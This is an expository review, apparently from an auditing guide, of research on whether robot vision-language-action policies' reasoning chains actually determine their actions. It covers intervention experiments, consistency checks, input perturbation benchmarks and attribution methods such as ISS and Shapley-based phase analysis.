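Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write six things before each action:

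| Part of the chain | What it might contain in the soup task |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the can of soup in the basket |
| Plan | Reach the soup, grasp it, move to the basket, release it |
| Subtask | Reach the soup |
| Move | Move left |
| Gripper | The gripper's pixel position in the image |
| Objects | The name of each object and the corners of a box around it |

OpenVLA generates tokens one after another, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. The action tokens come last, so the reasoning chain is an input to them, just as the instruction is. The chain slows the policy, which generates about 350 tokens per step instead of 7. Keeping the plan or the subtask fixed for several steps recovered some of the lost time.

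No large robot dataset contained text like this, so the team generated it for more than 2.5 million recorded steps. Software derived the "move" phrase from what the robot did over the next four steps, and an object detector supplied the boxes. Google's Gemini then received the instruction, a description of the scene and the movements, and wrote a plan and a short reason for each subtask and movement.

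Gemini therefore had access to each movement when it wrote the explanation, and nobody had recorded the human operators' own reasons. The policy learned from these after-the-fact explanations to write its own before acting. An auditor shouldn't assume that such training makes the policy's explanations accurate accounts of how it chooses actions.

In 314 real-robot trials per policy, the chains did raise the success rate, by 28 percentage points over OpenVLA without reasoning. The team also tested whether people could correct the robot through its text. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose from 32% to 80% when the team rewrote the chain once per rollout using a person's feedback in ordinary language.

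This seemed to restore what auditors had with language-model planners, a plan they could read, edit and test. Because it is an intervention, it is good evidence that text can redirect this policy, but it is weaker evidence about the chains the policy writes unaided. The person supplied information the policy lacked, on tasks it usually failed. On an ordinary run, the images and the instruction may be enough to determine the action, whatever the chain contains.

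### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "functional" if it improves the robot's performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. The 28-point gain makes these two properties easy to confuse. For example, practice at naming objects might teach a network to see them better, even if the text it writes has no effect on the motion.

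Developers can train for usefulness directly. Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, sample several candidate chains for each demonstration from a model that has already seen the correct action. They then favour the chains that best help to predict that action. A candidate chain $Z$ gets the weight

$$w(Z) = \frac{p(Z, A \mid C)}{q(Z \mid C, A)},$$

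where $C$ is the image and task, $A$ the correct action, $p$ the probability that the policy would write the chain and then take the action, and $q$ the probability that the model which saw the action would propose the chain. The program picks one candidate at random in proportion to these weights, and trains the final policy on the chosen chains.

On a simulated benchmark of 90 LIBERO tasks, this approach did better than writing out every part of the template and halved the length of the reasoning chains. Listing all visible objects was a distraction. A policy trained to list everything named only the objects that mattered in 0.03% of its chains, compared with more than 25% for the refined policy. This process selects for text that helps, but text can help for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

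Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by intervention. They divide a driving policy's chain into three steps: $z_1$ describes the scene, $z_2$ justifies a manoeuvre and $z_3$ names it. If a fallen tree blocks the road, these might be "a tree blocks our lane", "the next lane is clear, so we can go round" and "change lane". For a chain of $K$ steps, a policy is faithful if, for any step $k$ and any replacement text $r$,

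$$\Pr\big(a \mid o,\; z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},\; \mathrm{do}(z_k = r)\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K} \Pr(z_{k+1},\dots,z_K \mid r)\;\Pr(a \mid z_K).$$

The left side is the probability of action $a$ when an auditor overwrites step $k$, given the observation $o$ and the earlier steps. On the right, the policy generates the remaining steps from the replacement, the sum covers every continuation it might generate, and the action depends only on the last step. Changing one step must therefore change the action through that step and the steps that follow from it, and by no other route. If the auditor overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if everything in the images favours going straight.

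This standard is very strict because the observation appears on the left side of the equation but not on the right. A robot arm can't satisfy it literally, since "Pick up the soup" doesn't give the can's position to the nearest millimetre and the arm needs the images to find it. A more practical test for an arm is whether the text determines the choice between soup and ketchup, while the images supply the positions.

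### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train a policy on such interventions directly. They use five checks that need only the finished record:

| Pair | Question |
|---|---|
| Observation and scene description | Is the description true of the images? |
| Scene description and justification | Does the justification follow from the description? |
| Justification and named manoeuvre | Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification? |
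| Named manoeuvre and trajectory | Does the car do what the manoeuvre calls for? |
| Justification and trajectory | Does the motion also fit the reason given? |

Each of the five checks scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The chain's score is the product of these scores, so one failure makes it zero.

They argue that passing is necessary for faithfulness, because a faithful policy derives each step from the one before, so the steps should agree. Passing is not sufficient, because a policy could produce the same record by computing its trajectory directly from the images and writing a chain of reasoning that happens to agree at every point.

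The claim of necessity also assumes that the policy draws sensible conclusions at each step. Suppose a car's chain includes a dog that isn't there, and the car brakes because of that text. The reasoning produced the action, so it is faithful in the ordinary sense, but it fails the first check. An auditor should therefore treat a failed check as a sign that something is wrong with the chain, but not necessarily that the chain is unfaithful.

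Before building on these checks, the team examined Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from Nvidia. They compared a version trained to imitate demonstrations with one trained further by reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning chains differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The team then recorded which version's planned trajectory was closer to the human driver's actual path.

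Reasoning and driving improved together only loosely, less closely than we would expect if better reasoning had produced the better driving. The version trained with reinforcement learning gained most reliably in side-to-side accuracy when its reasoning was also better. But it often gained when both versions' reasoning chains misdescribed the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the older version's reasoning. When the two chains were alike, accuracy along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right. Comparing the quality of the text with the quality of the driving can suggest that the text doesn't affect the driving, but confirming this requires changing the text and checking whether the driving changes.

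They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to run the five checks automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the training examples. The team had first compared its labels with those of four human annotators on 100 chains, and it agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio, a much smaller model than Gemini, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs) of 87% on held-out examples. It did worst, at 78%, on whether the justification follows from the scene.

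The team then used the critic's scores as a reward. After training on about 100,000 American driving scenes, they tested the policies on about 20,000 German ones:

| Training | Chains that pass all five checks | Average trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Reward from Pinocchio and accurate trajectories | 61.4% | 4.32 |

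Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent reasoning chains with a small loss of accuracy, though almost four in ten chains still failed at least one check. Gemini scored the chains and had also labeled the critic's training data, so part of the gain could reflect a fit to Gemini's labeling tendencies.

In another test, the team edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained policy recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. These rates correspond to about five and three successes, so the ratio of 1.6 reflects a difference of only about two scenes.

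### Replacing the reasoning text

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, shows that a consistency check can be badly misleading. The researchers ran Alpamayo and another driving VLA, ORION, in a driving simulator. They first measured how often the speed change stated in the reasoning chain matched the one in the planned motion. ORION's match rate ranged from 74% to 100% across the situations tested. Alpamayo 1.5's rate fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, where it had often slowed to a crawl early but kept generating instructions to slow down.

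The team then overwrote ORION's text, which changed its driving, but apparently not through what the text meant. They took reasoning that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81% of steps and 0.43 metres. A string made only of the word "depicts", repeated, shortened the distance by 0.85 metres.

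Alpamayo 1.5 gave the opposite result. On the same empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the distance planned over two seconds by 0.35 and 0.39 metres respectively, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the team kept inserting the text about a car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after about six seconds.

Alpamayo 1.5 also provided a real example of reasoning that was false but still affected the model's actions. On a suburban road, its reasoning chains described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four trials. Replacing the chains with text about accelerating let it finish the route every time.

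As a control, Nguyen and colleagues put each model's own text back through the same replacement software, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments. They treat their figures for Alpamayo as upper bounds, because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model and probably made it rely more on the text than it would on a real road. They also found that the text had less influence when an obstacle was easy to see.

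### The DeepThinkVLA experiment

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran a similar test on a robot arm and measured how much of the action depends on the chain. They used DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a new chain before every chunk of ten actions. Their edit replaces each object name in a text with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, the chain, both or neither.

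The tasks were the ten in LIBERO-Goal, where only language determines what the robot should do. Each condition had 600 rollouts, with 20 starting states per task under each of three random seeds.

| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| B | Correct | Written from the correct instruction, then altered | 76.5% |
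| C | Altered | Written from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| D | Altered | Written from the correct instruction, then inserted | 59.3% |

The main comparison is between C and D. Both have the same wrong instruction and the same starting states, but in D the policy receives the chain it would have written for the right instruction. The goal can't be inferred from the images, and the instruction names the wrong object, so only the inserted chain identifies the right task. If the policy ignored the chain's content, it should have done as badly in D as in C.

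D did better by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved. If the inserted chain made no difference, all ten would improve by chance about once in 1,024 tries, so the action depends on the chain.

But D's success rate was still 38.0 points below A's. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues had written down a prediction that a correct chain would recover nearly all of the loss, leaving a gap of 5 to 15 points. Without that prediction, the 47.8-point recovery might have been taken as evidence that the chain almost entirely determines the robot's actions. The correct chain recovered a little over half of the success lost to the wrong instruction, and the amount varied greatly between tasks. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3% to 90%, while success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose from zero to 10%.

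The wrong instruction probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, since the policy still receives it along with the chain. Two contradictory texts might also disrupt the policy's actions in a way that neither would alone. The insertion method might contribute too, because it doubled the markers around the chain. The team re-inserted an unaltered chain to check this at only one moment, and the first action changed by up to about a quarter of that action's largest movement component. Nguyen and colleagues controlled for this much more thoroughly.

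Condition B shows the same dependence in reverse, as altering the chain under a correct instruction lowered performance by 20.8 points. The team watched five of these rollouts on the stove task. In three, the altered chain named an object that wasn't in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, it named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot moved towards it. Five rollouts are far too few to establish a pattern, but these results would make sense if the chain can redirect the arm only towards an object the cameras show.

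These results come from one policy on one suite. In earlier runs on all four LIBERO suites, altering the chain lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 on the others, where the scene does more to determine the task. Other policies may rely on the chain to a different degree. Trinh and colleagues cite a test that gave GraspVLA a chain for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the chain's task in 94% of trials and the instruction's task in none.

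### Checking reasoning while the robot runs

Auditors run these experiments before or after deployment. Two groups have tried to use the reasoning text while the robot is operating to catch a bad action before the robot carries it out.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, start from the observation that a plan can be right while the motion is wrong. Their policy, a version of π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) trained to alternate between text and motion, wrote correct plans for every familiar task in LIBERO-Long. Most of its failures came from motions that didn't carry out the plan, such as grasping the cream cheese after writing "pick up the soup". Their method, SEAL, has three steps:

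1. The policy writes its next subtask and samples ten different action sequences for it.
2. Copies of the simulator run each sequence until the policy is ready to write again.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the first and last images with the text and decides whether the subtask is complete. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. With a changed viewpoint and background, it succeeded on 45%, more than 17 points above the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar skills, considering ten sequences instead of one raised success by 15 points. This doesn't help if all ten are bad, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between the gripper and an object. A real robot would need a learned model of the world, or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, in place of the simulator.

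Unlike Foutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues use "lack of faithfulness" to mean a mismatch between plan and outcome. By their definition, a robot that reaches for the soup because of its plan and then drops the can would count as unfaithful. SEAL doesn't change how the policy computes any of its ten sequences, but the text affects which one the robot executes, because GPT-4o uses the text to choose among them. An auditor can then truthfully report that the robot executed the chosen motion because it fitted the plan, even if the policy itself made little use of the plan.

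*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUST, which intervenes earlier, while the policy is still writing its reasoning. TRUST compares the text with the camera images and doesn't examine the action. To train it, the team sampled six reasoning chains for each scene and kept the scenes where the chains contradicted one another. A vision-language model then labelled each chain correct or incorrect, and TRUST learned to predict that label from the images and an unfinished chain.

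During a run, it estimates after every token how likely the chain is to end up correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the policy's ten most probable next tokens and adjusts their probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{\beta\,(g(w) - \bar g)}$$

Here $g(w)$ is the log-odds that the chain will be correct if it continues with token $w$, $\bar g$ is the average over the ten candidates, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In an invented example with only two candidates, suppose the policy gives "holding" a probability of 0.6 and "approaching" 0.3. The log-odds are 0.1 below average for "holding" and 0.1 above average for "approaching". With $\beta = 10$, "approaching" gets a probability of about 79%.

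On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST agreed with the judging model on 88.9% of reasoning chains, and steering raised the share of correct chains from 75.9% to 90.0%. Steering also lowered the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% in the 300 simulated clips (out of 888) where the unsteered car had strayed furthest from the human driver's route. Over all 888 clips, the drop was small and not statistically significant. TRUST changed only the text, not the policy's parameters, so the improvement in driving must have come through the text. Steering made each decision take about 81% longer.

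On DeepThinkVLA, the reasoning text improved but the robot's success rate did not. Correct statements about whether the gripper held something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and correct choices of next action from 68.8% to 85.9%, but success over 1,509 rollouts went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Karnik and colleagues therefore distinguish correctability (whether someone can detect and fix bad reasoning) from actionability (whether fixing it changes the behaviour as intended).

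They then replaced DeepThinkVLA's chains outright, in 100 rollouts for each version:

| Chain given to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Choice of action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The gripper commands changed in 19% to 27% of the edited chunks, but the changes had no clear relation to the new text's meaning. In the unedited runs, when a chain called for a grasp or a release, the fingers moved the right way 9% of the time, moved the wrong way 15% of the time, and hardly moved in the remaining cases. Those remaining cases are hard to interpret because a gripper that is still approaching the can, or already holding it, doesn't need to move.

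This is the same policy that recovered 47.8 points in Trinh and colleagues' experiment, but the two results can be reconciled. Trinh and colleagues made the instruction wrong, so the policy could get the right goal only from the reasoning chain. Karnik and colleagues kept the instruction right throughout, so the policy already had the goal and could do without the chain.

Condition B is harder to reconcile with this, because the instruction was also correct there and altering the chain still lowered performance by 20.8 points. That result was on LIBERO-Goal, however, and 100 rollouts could easily be too few to detect a loss of the size that Trinh and colleagues saw on the other suites. The two groups also edited the text differently. The safest reading is that DeepThinkVLA uses the object names in its chain when nothing else determines which object to fetch. There is little sign that it uses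 the chain's statements about grasping to control the gripper.

### Images and latent vectors in place of text

Some policies reason in images instead of words. CoT-VLA, from 2025, predicts an image of what the camera should show later, then computes actions to bring about that scene. A person can view this image, just as they can watch the video from a world action model. Testing whether the image affects the actions is harder than testing text, because the auditor has to produce a convincing picture of a different future instead of changing one word.

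Other policies use latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are vectors that the network never turns into words or pictures. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that text is poorly suited to motor control. A step such as "pick up the soup" covers many action chunks, so it gives little guidance on the one the robot needs now, and words convey exact shapes and distances poorly. They add that predicted images tend to show where the robot should end up without specifying the next movement, and take a lot of computation to generate.

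Their policy writes up to two vectors, compresses each to 128 numbers, and uses them to generate the next 16 actions. During training, a second copy of the network has to predict the correct actions from the same numbers. The team calls the reasoning "verifiable" because of this test, but the test shows only that another copy of the network can use the vectors, and it gives a person no way to read them.

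The approach seems to work. On LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, average success rose from 58% with π0.5 to 64%. When the testers moved the objects, it rose from 27% to 39%. Developers may well accept the loss of readable text for gains like these, particularly if the text had little effect on the actions.

The team plotted the vectors along the directions in which they varied most. In one trial, a robot was reaching for a pair of green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. The plotted path began like those from runs with the socks on the left and ended near those from runs with the socks on the right. This is a correlation, and the vectors could have changed with the socks' position without controlling the arm. To test whether they control it, an auditor could insert the vectors from a run with the socks on the left into a run with the socks on the right and watch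 which way the arm goes.

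## Testing a policy by changing its instruction and its scene

All VLAs take in images and an instruction. An auditor can change either one and watch what the robot does, without looking inside the network. This works even on the many VLAs that write no reasoning an auditor could edit. It also works on a hosted model, as long as the auditor controls the inputs.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a VLA that put a can of soup in a basket when asked, as in its training demonstrations. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor.

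### Following an instruction or repeating a motion

A high benchmark score would not have revealed this problem, because the test scenes in standard LIBERO closely resemble the demonstrations. Suppose one policy finds the soup and the basket in the image, while another has learned only that this scene calls for a certain reach, grasp and release. Both put the soup in the basket, and both could score above 90%. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a case where they would act differently:

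| Change | A policy that follows the instruction | A policy that repeats a motion |
|---|---|---|
| "Soup" becomes "milk" | Fetches the milk | Fetches the soup |
| No instruction | Has no request to carry out | Fetches the soup |
| Basket moved 5 cm | Puts the soup in the basket | Puts the soup where the basket was |

The procedure is the same for each change:

1. Choose tasks that the policy usually completes, and measure its normal success rate again in the same batch of runs.
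2. Restart the scene from the same state, with the same random seed and starting noise, and change one input.
3. Let the policy run to the end. One different movement changes the next image, which changes the next movement, so a single inference doesn't show how the attempt will turn out.
4. Record whether the original task succeeded, where the arm went and what it grasped.

The last step matters because the same success rate can result from very different behavior. If changing "soup" to "milk" lowers the success rate for fetching the soup to zero, the arm may have fetched the milk or it may have frozen. Only fetching the milk would show that the policy used the new word correctly.

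### Empty, wrong and negated instructions

Grant and colleagues tested five VLAs on LIBERO with the correct instruction and with none. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous values instead of action tokens. SmolVLA is a small policy with 450 million parameters, and X-VLA has about a billion. Each cell gives the success rate with the correct instruction, then with an empty one:

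| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% | 92% → 58% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% | 98% → 48% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% | – |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | – | – |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction on LIBERO-Object, where a policy can infer the task from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, its success rate without an instruction was 12%, close to the 10% that a policy would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

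Results from the other policies show that the scene is only part of the explanation. π0.5 and SmolVLA were tested on the same informative scenes in LIBERO-Object, yet with an empty instruction π0.5 lost about two thirds of its successes and SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts. They may depend on the instruction more than OpenVLA-OFT does, but an empty instruction is also unlike anything in their training and could disrupt them for that reason alone. In a smaller test, SmolVLA succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts with the true instruction and failed all 12 with empty, one-token or irrelevant text. On MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, a different SmolVLA checkpoint's success rate fell only from 85% to 82% on easy tasks without the instruction, but from 62% to 41% on hard ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result from one checkpoint and its tasks holds for every model with the same name.

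Naming the wrong object avoids part of this problem because the instruction still looks ordinary. When the instruction named a different object, X-VLA still completed the original LIBERO-Object task in 60% to 90% of attempts. GR00T N1.5 completed it in 50%, compared with 70% when it had no instruction, so the wrong name had some effect. On LIBERO-Goal, X-VLA completed the original task in 4% to 10% of attempts when given the wrong name, and GR00T N1.5 completed it in none.

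Grant and colleagues swapped the object names in π0.5's instructions and compared where the gripper finished. They found no statistically significant difference on any of three suites, though with only 60 rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial they could easily have missed a difference there. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but doesn't use it to decide where to go.

The measurement doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Every LIBERO-Object task ends at the basket, so the gripper would finish in the same place whether it had fetched the soup or the milk. A better measure would be which object the gripper closed on first. Some part of the instruction must also affect where π0.5 goes on LIBERO-Goal, or it couldn't achieve a 92.6% success rate across ten different tasks in the same scene.

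The team also put "do not" before the task in π0.5's instruction. The policy completed the forbidden task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% with the normal instruction. The difference is only three attempts, so there is no sign that the prohibition had any effect. This is a serious failure for anyone who hopes to stop a robot by telling it what not to do. It is weaker evidence that the policy ignores language, because a policy that responded to "soup" and "basket" but had never learned what "not" means would do the same. Robot demonstrations show people doing what the instruction asks, so a network has little chance to learn about prohibitions from them.

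Grant and colleagues list changing the instruction partway through a rollout among their test conditions, but don't report a separate result for it. If the instruction changes from soup to milk while the gripper is still above the table, a policy that uses the instruction throughout should switch to the milk, while one that used it only to select a motion at the start would continue toward the soup.

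These tests also depend heavily on the starting layout. The π0.5 figures come from 500 attempts per suite, but each task always started from the same state, so each suite covers only ten layouts. On one LIBERO-Long task, π0.5 failed with 25 consecutive seeds but succeeded with 23 and 20 of the 25 seeds in the neighbouring ranges. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 23 of the 25 seeds on which π0.5 failed. An auditor who tried only one range could have concluded either that π0.5 always fails this task or that it usually succeeds.

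### Moving the objects, the camera and the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a benchmark that applies seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks. As *LoopVLA* (2026) explains, some alter only the appearance of the scene, such as its lighting, and others alter its arrangement or the instruction. These are the average success rates over the four suites:

| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
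| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background textures | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of the objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

Grant and colleagues give OpenVLA-OFT's standard LIBERO score as 97.1%, so the changes lowered it by more than 27 points overall. Changing the starting pose lowered it the most. The policy may be repeating a sequence of relative movements, which would finish in the wrong place from a new starting point. It may also fail because the arm looks different in the images when it starts elsewhere, and the policy has never seen that view. The success rate can't distinguish between these explanations, but a plot of the gripper's path might.

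On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of attempts with changed wording, but it may not have needed the instruction, since it succeeded in 96% of Grant and colleagues' attempts without one. On LIBERO-Goal, where it does need the instruction, changed wording reduced success to 53.2%. An auditor should therefore test a policy with an empty instruction before treating its tolerance of paraphrases as evidence that it understands language.

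LIBERO-PRO, also from 2025, tests more directly whether policies have memorised positions by moving the objects. Grant and colleagues report that, in its tests, slight moves reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero on every task. π0.5's success rates on the four suites fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Policies given an instruction for a task they had not trained on had a success rate of about zero on every suite. We would expect these failures from policies that repeat their demonstrations.

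By late 2026, newer policies were doing much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its world action model, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, and places π0.5 2.1 points behind. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another policy, ABot-M0, fell from 96.75% to 80.03% across 10,030 altered versions without extra training. *RoboSeed* notes that this comparison doesn't establish a cause, since the kinds of change differ in difficulty.

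π0.5's results on the two benchmarks are hard to square if robustness is a single quality. It averaged about 86% over the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, yet managed no more than 38% on any suite when LIBERO-PRO moved the objects. The tests may have used different checkpoints, but an average over seven changes can also conceal a weakness to one of them. *ΔWAM* itself notes that its method doesn't solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements. An auditor who wants to know whether a robot will cope with a basket in a new place should move the basket, by the distances that people are likely to move it.

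A failure after a change does not always mean the policy is faulty. When Grant and colleagues flipped the camera images horizontally and vertically, the success rate of every model they tested dropped to zero. But even a policy that located the soup perfectly in a mirrored image would reach to the wrong side of the table. In a fair test, the correct action must still be possible after the change and clear from the inputs.

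Some policies do not repeat fixed positions in every setting. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a real robot arm, and in a control test it reached for an object they had moved 10 to 15 cm. Their evidence that the policy's motions are tied to fixed positions comes mainly from replacing activations inside the network, which is a different kind of test from moving an object.

### Which parts of an image affect the action

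Moving whole objects tests one explanation at a time. To find what the policy responds to in an image, an auditor can blur parts of the image and measure how much the action changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call their version the interventional significance score (ISS) in *Embodied Interpretability*.

The program first records the action the policy chooses for the original image. It then makes 100 copies, each with a random selection of squares from a 7-by-7 grid blurred, and runs the policy on every copy. A region's score is the average change in the action over the copies where that region was blurred:

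$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\, \lVert \hat a_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $p$ is the probability that a square stays sharp, and $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if region $i$ is sharp in copy $k$ and 0 if it is blurred. The action for the original image is $a^*$, and the action for copy $k$ is $\hat a_k$. The team used $N = 100$ and $p = 0.3$, so the sum is divided by 70.

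Suppose 70 copies blur the soup and their squared differences add up to 2.8. The soup's score is then 2.8 / 70 = 0.04. If 70 copies blur a patch of wall and their squared differences add up to 1.4, the wall scores 0.02, even if blurring the wall has no effect, because many of those copies also blur the soup. The scores are therefore useful only for ranking regions.

With a flow-matching policy such as π0.5, every copy needs the same starting noise. The method also works poorly when several actions are good. If blurring a shadow makes the arm pass the milk on the left instead of the right, the shadow gets a high score, even though both routes lead to the soup.

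Zhang and colleagues used these scores to test whether a policy that depends on the background performs worse. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones. The simulator labelled which pixels showed the arm, the relevant objects and their supports, or the background. For each task, the team took the top 10% of the score map and calculated the share that lay in the background, which they call the nuisance mass ratio.

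Its correlation with task success was −0.77, so tasks where the background had more influence tended to have lower success rates. The correlation is fairly strong, but several things weaken it as evidence. The team tried five cut-offs and featured the 10% one because it gave the strongest correlation. The plot has a point for each task under each of five seeds, but most tasks had nearly the same success rate across seeds, so the 205 points carry little more information than 41 would. Success also averaged 59% on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. An unfamiliar scene could both lower success and make the policy more sensitive to the background, without the background causing the failures. Testing whether the background causes them would mean changing it and counting the failures.

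Attention maps produce a similar-looking picture with less computation. They are heat maps of the weight that a layer's attention gives to each part of the image. A bright patch over the soup means that the layer gave the soup a lot of weight, but later layers may discard what they receive from that patch. Information from a dim patch may also have been passed on in an earlier layer. Because the map shows only part of the computation, the auditor still has to change a patch to find out whether it affects the action.

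Zhang and colleagues compared ISS and attention in what they call a fidelity test. They altered only the background in 1,000 episodes, by adding texture, warping it or blurring patches, and checked whether larger changes in the map went with larger changes in the action. Depending on the alteration, the correlation was 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, and 0.33 to 0.47 for the size of each patch's vector, another common shortcut.

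ISS had an advantage here because it is calculated from changes in the action, and the test scores maps by how well they track those changes. The attention maps also came from the last block of the image encoder, before the instruction enters the network, so they would be identical whether the robot had to fetch the soup or the milk. Maps from later layers might have done better, so the comparison doesn't show how good attention maps can be.

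In one example where the robot had to close a jar, ISS gave high scores to the gripper and the lid in the wrist camera's image. Under four kinds of disturbance, background made up 2% to 15% of the top-scoring area in the wrist view, compared with 24% to 56% in the front view. An auditor who checked only one camera could get the wrong impression. Scoring one moment took about 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for a normal inference, so the method suits investigation after the event better than live monitoring.

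### When each input matters

ISS measures how one action changes, but a large early change may do no harm if the policy later corrects it. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) instead measure the effect on the finished task and identify the stage at which the policy needed each input.

The method starts with a successful rollout and divides it into phases wherever the motion changes markedly, such as when the arm stops reaching and starts to lift. The tested policy, OpenVLA-OFT, has four inputs: an outside camera, a wrist camera, the joint state and the instruction. Each input in each phase forms a block. The program replaces selected blocks with uninformative substitutes (an average image, an average joint state or an empty instruction) and reruns the task from the same starting state. The policy receives new images from wherever the arm has ended up, so an early mistake can carry through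 to the end.

Removing one block at a time would miss inputs that can stand in for each other. Suppose the robot can find the soup with either camera. Removing the outside camera does no harm, and neither does removing the wrist camera, so both appear useless. Kim and Park therefore begin with every block replaced, restore them one by one in random order, and give each block credit for any gain in success when it returns:

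$$\hat\phi_b = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big[ V(P_\ell \cup \{b\}) - V(P_\ell) \big]$$

Here $V$ is the success of a run with the given blocks intact, $P_\ell$ is the set of blocks restored before block $b$ in order $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of orders. This average estimates the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide credit among players. In the two-camera example, whichever camera is restored first gets credit for the success, so each camera's average credit is one half.

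Five phases and four inputs make 20 blocks. The 128 orders that Kim and Park used require 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for one task. Testing every combination would take more than a million runs.

In 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important input changed at least once between consecutive phases. On LIBERO-Goal, the instruction mattered most in the early phases, and the wrist camera and joint state became more important later. The policy may use the instruction to choose a goal, then rely mainly on the camera and joint state to reach it. These results also suggest that an auditor who changes the instruction late in a rollout may see no effect, even if the policy depended on it at the start.

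To check the rankings, Kim and Park replaced one to five of the top-ranked blocks and measured how much success fell. Their method scored 0.81 on this test, compared with 0.67 for a ranking based on immediate changes in the action and 0.28 for a random one. ISS also relies on immediate changes, but they did not test it. Removing one block at a time scored 0.78, which isn't clearly worse than their method. It did much worse on the reverse test, where the policy keeps only the top-ranked blocks, but no method did well there.

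The reruns also showed why an auditor should record task success separately from the arm's path. Among pairs of blocks that seemed able to substitute for each other, the later input often restored task success after the earlier one was lost. In 62.5% of cases, it did so without moving the arm back towards its original path. An auditor who compared only the paths would have counted these cases as lasting damage.

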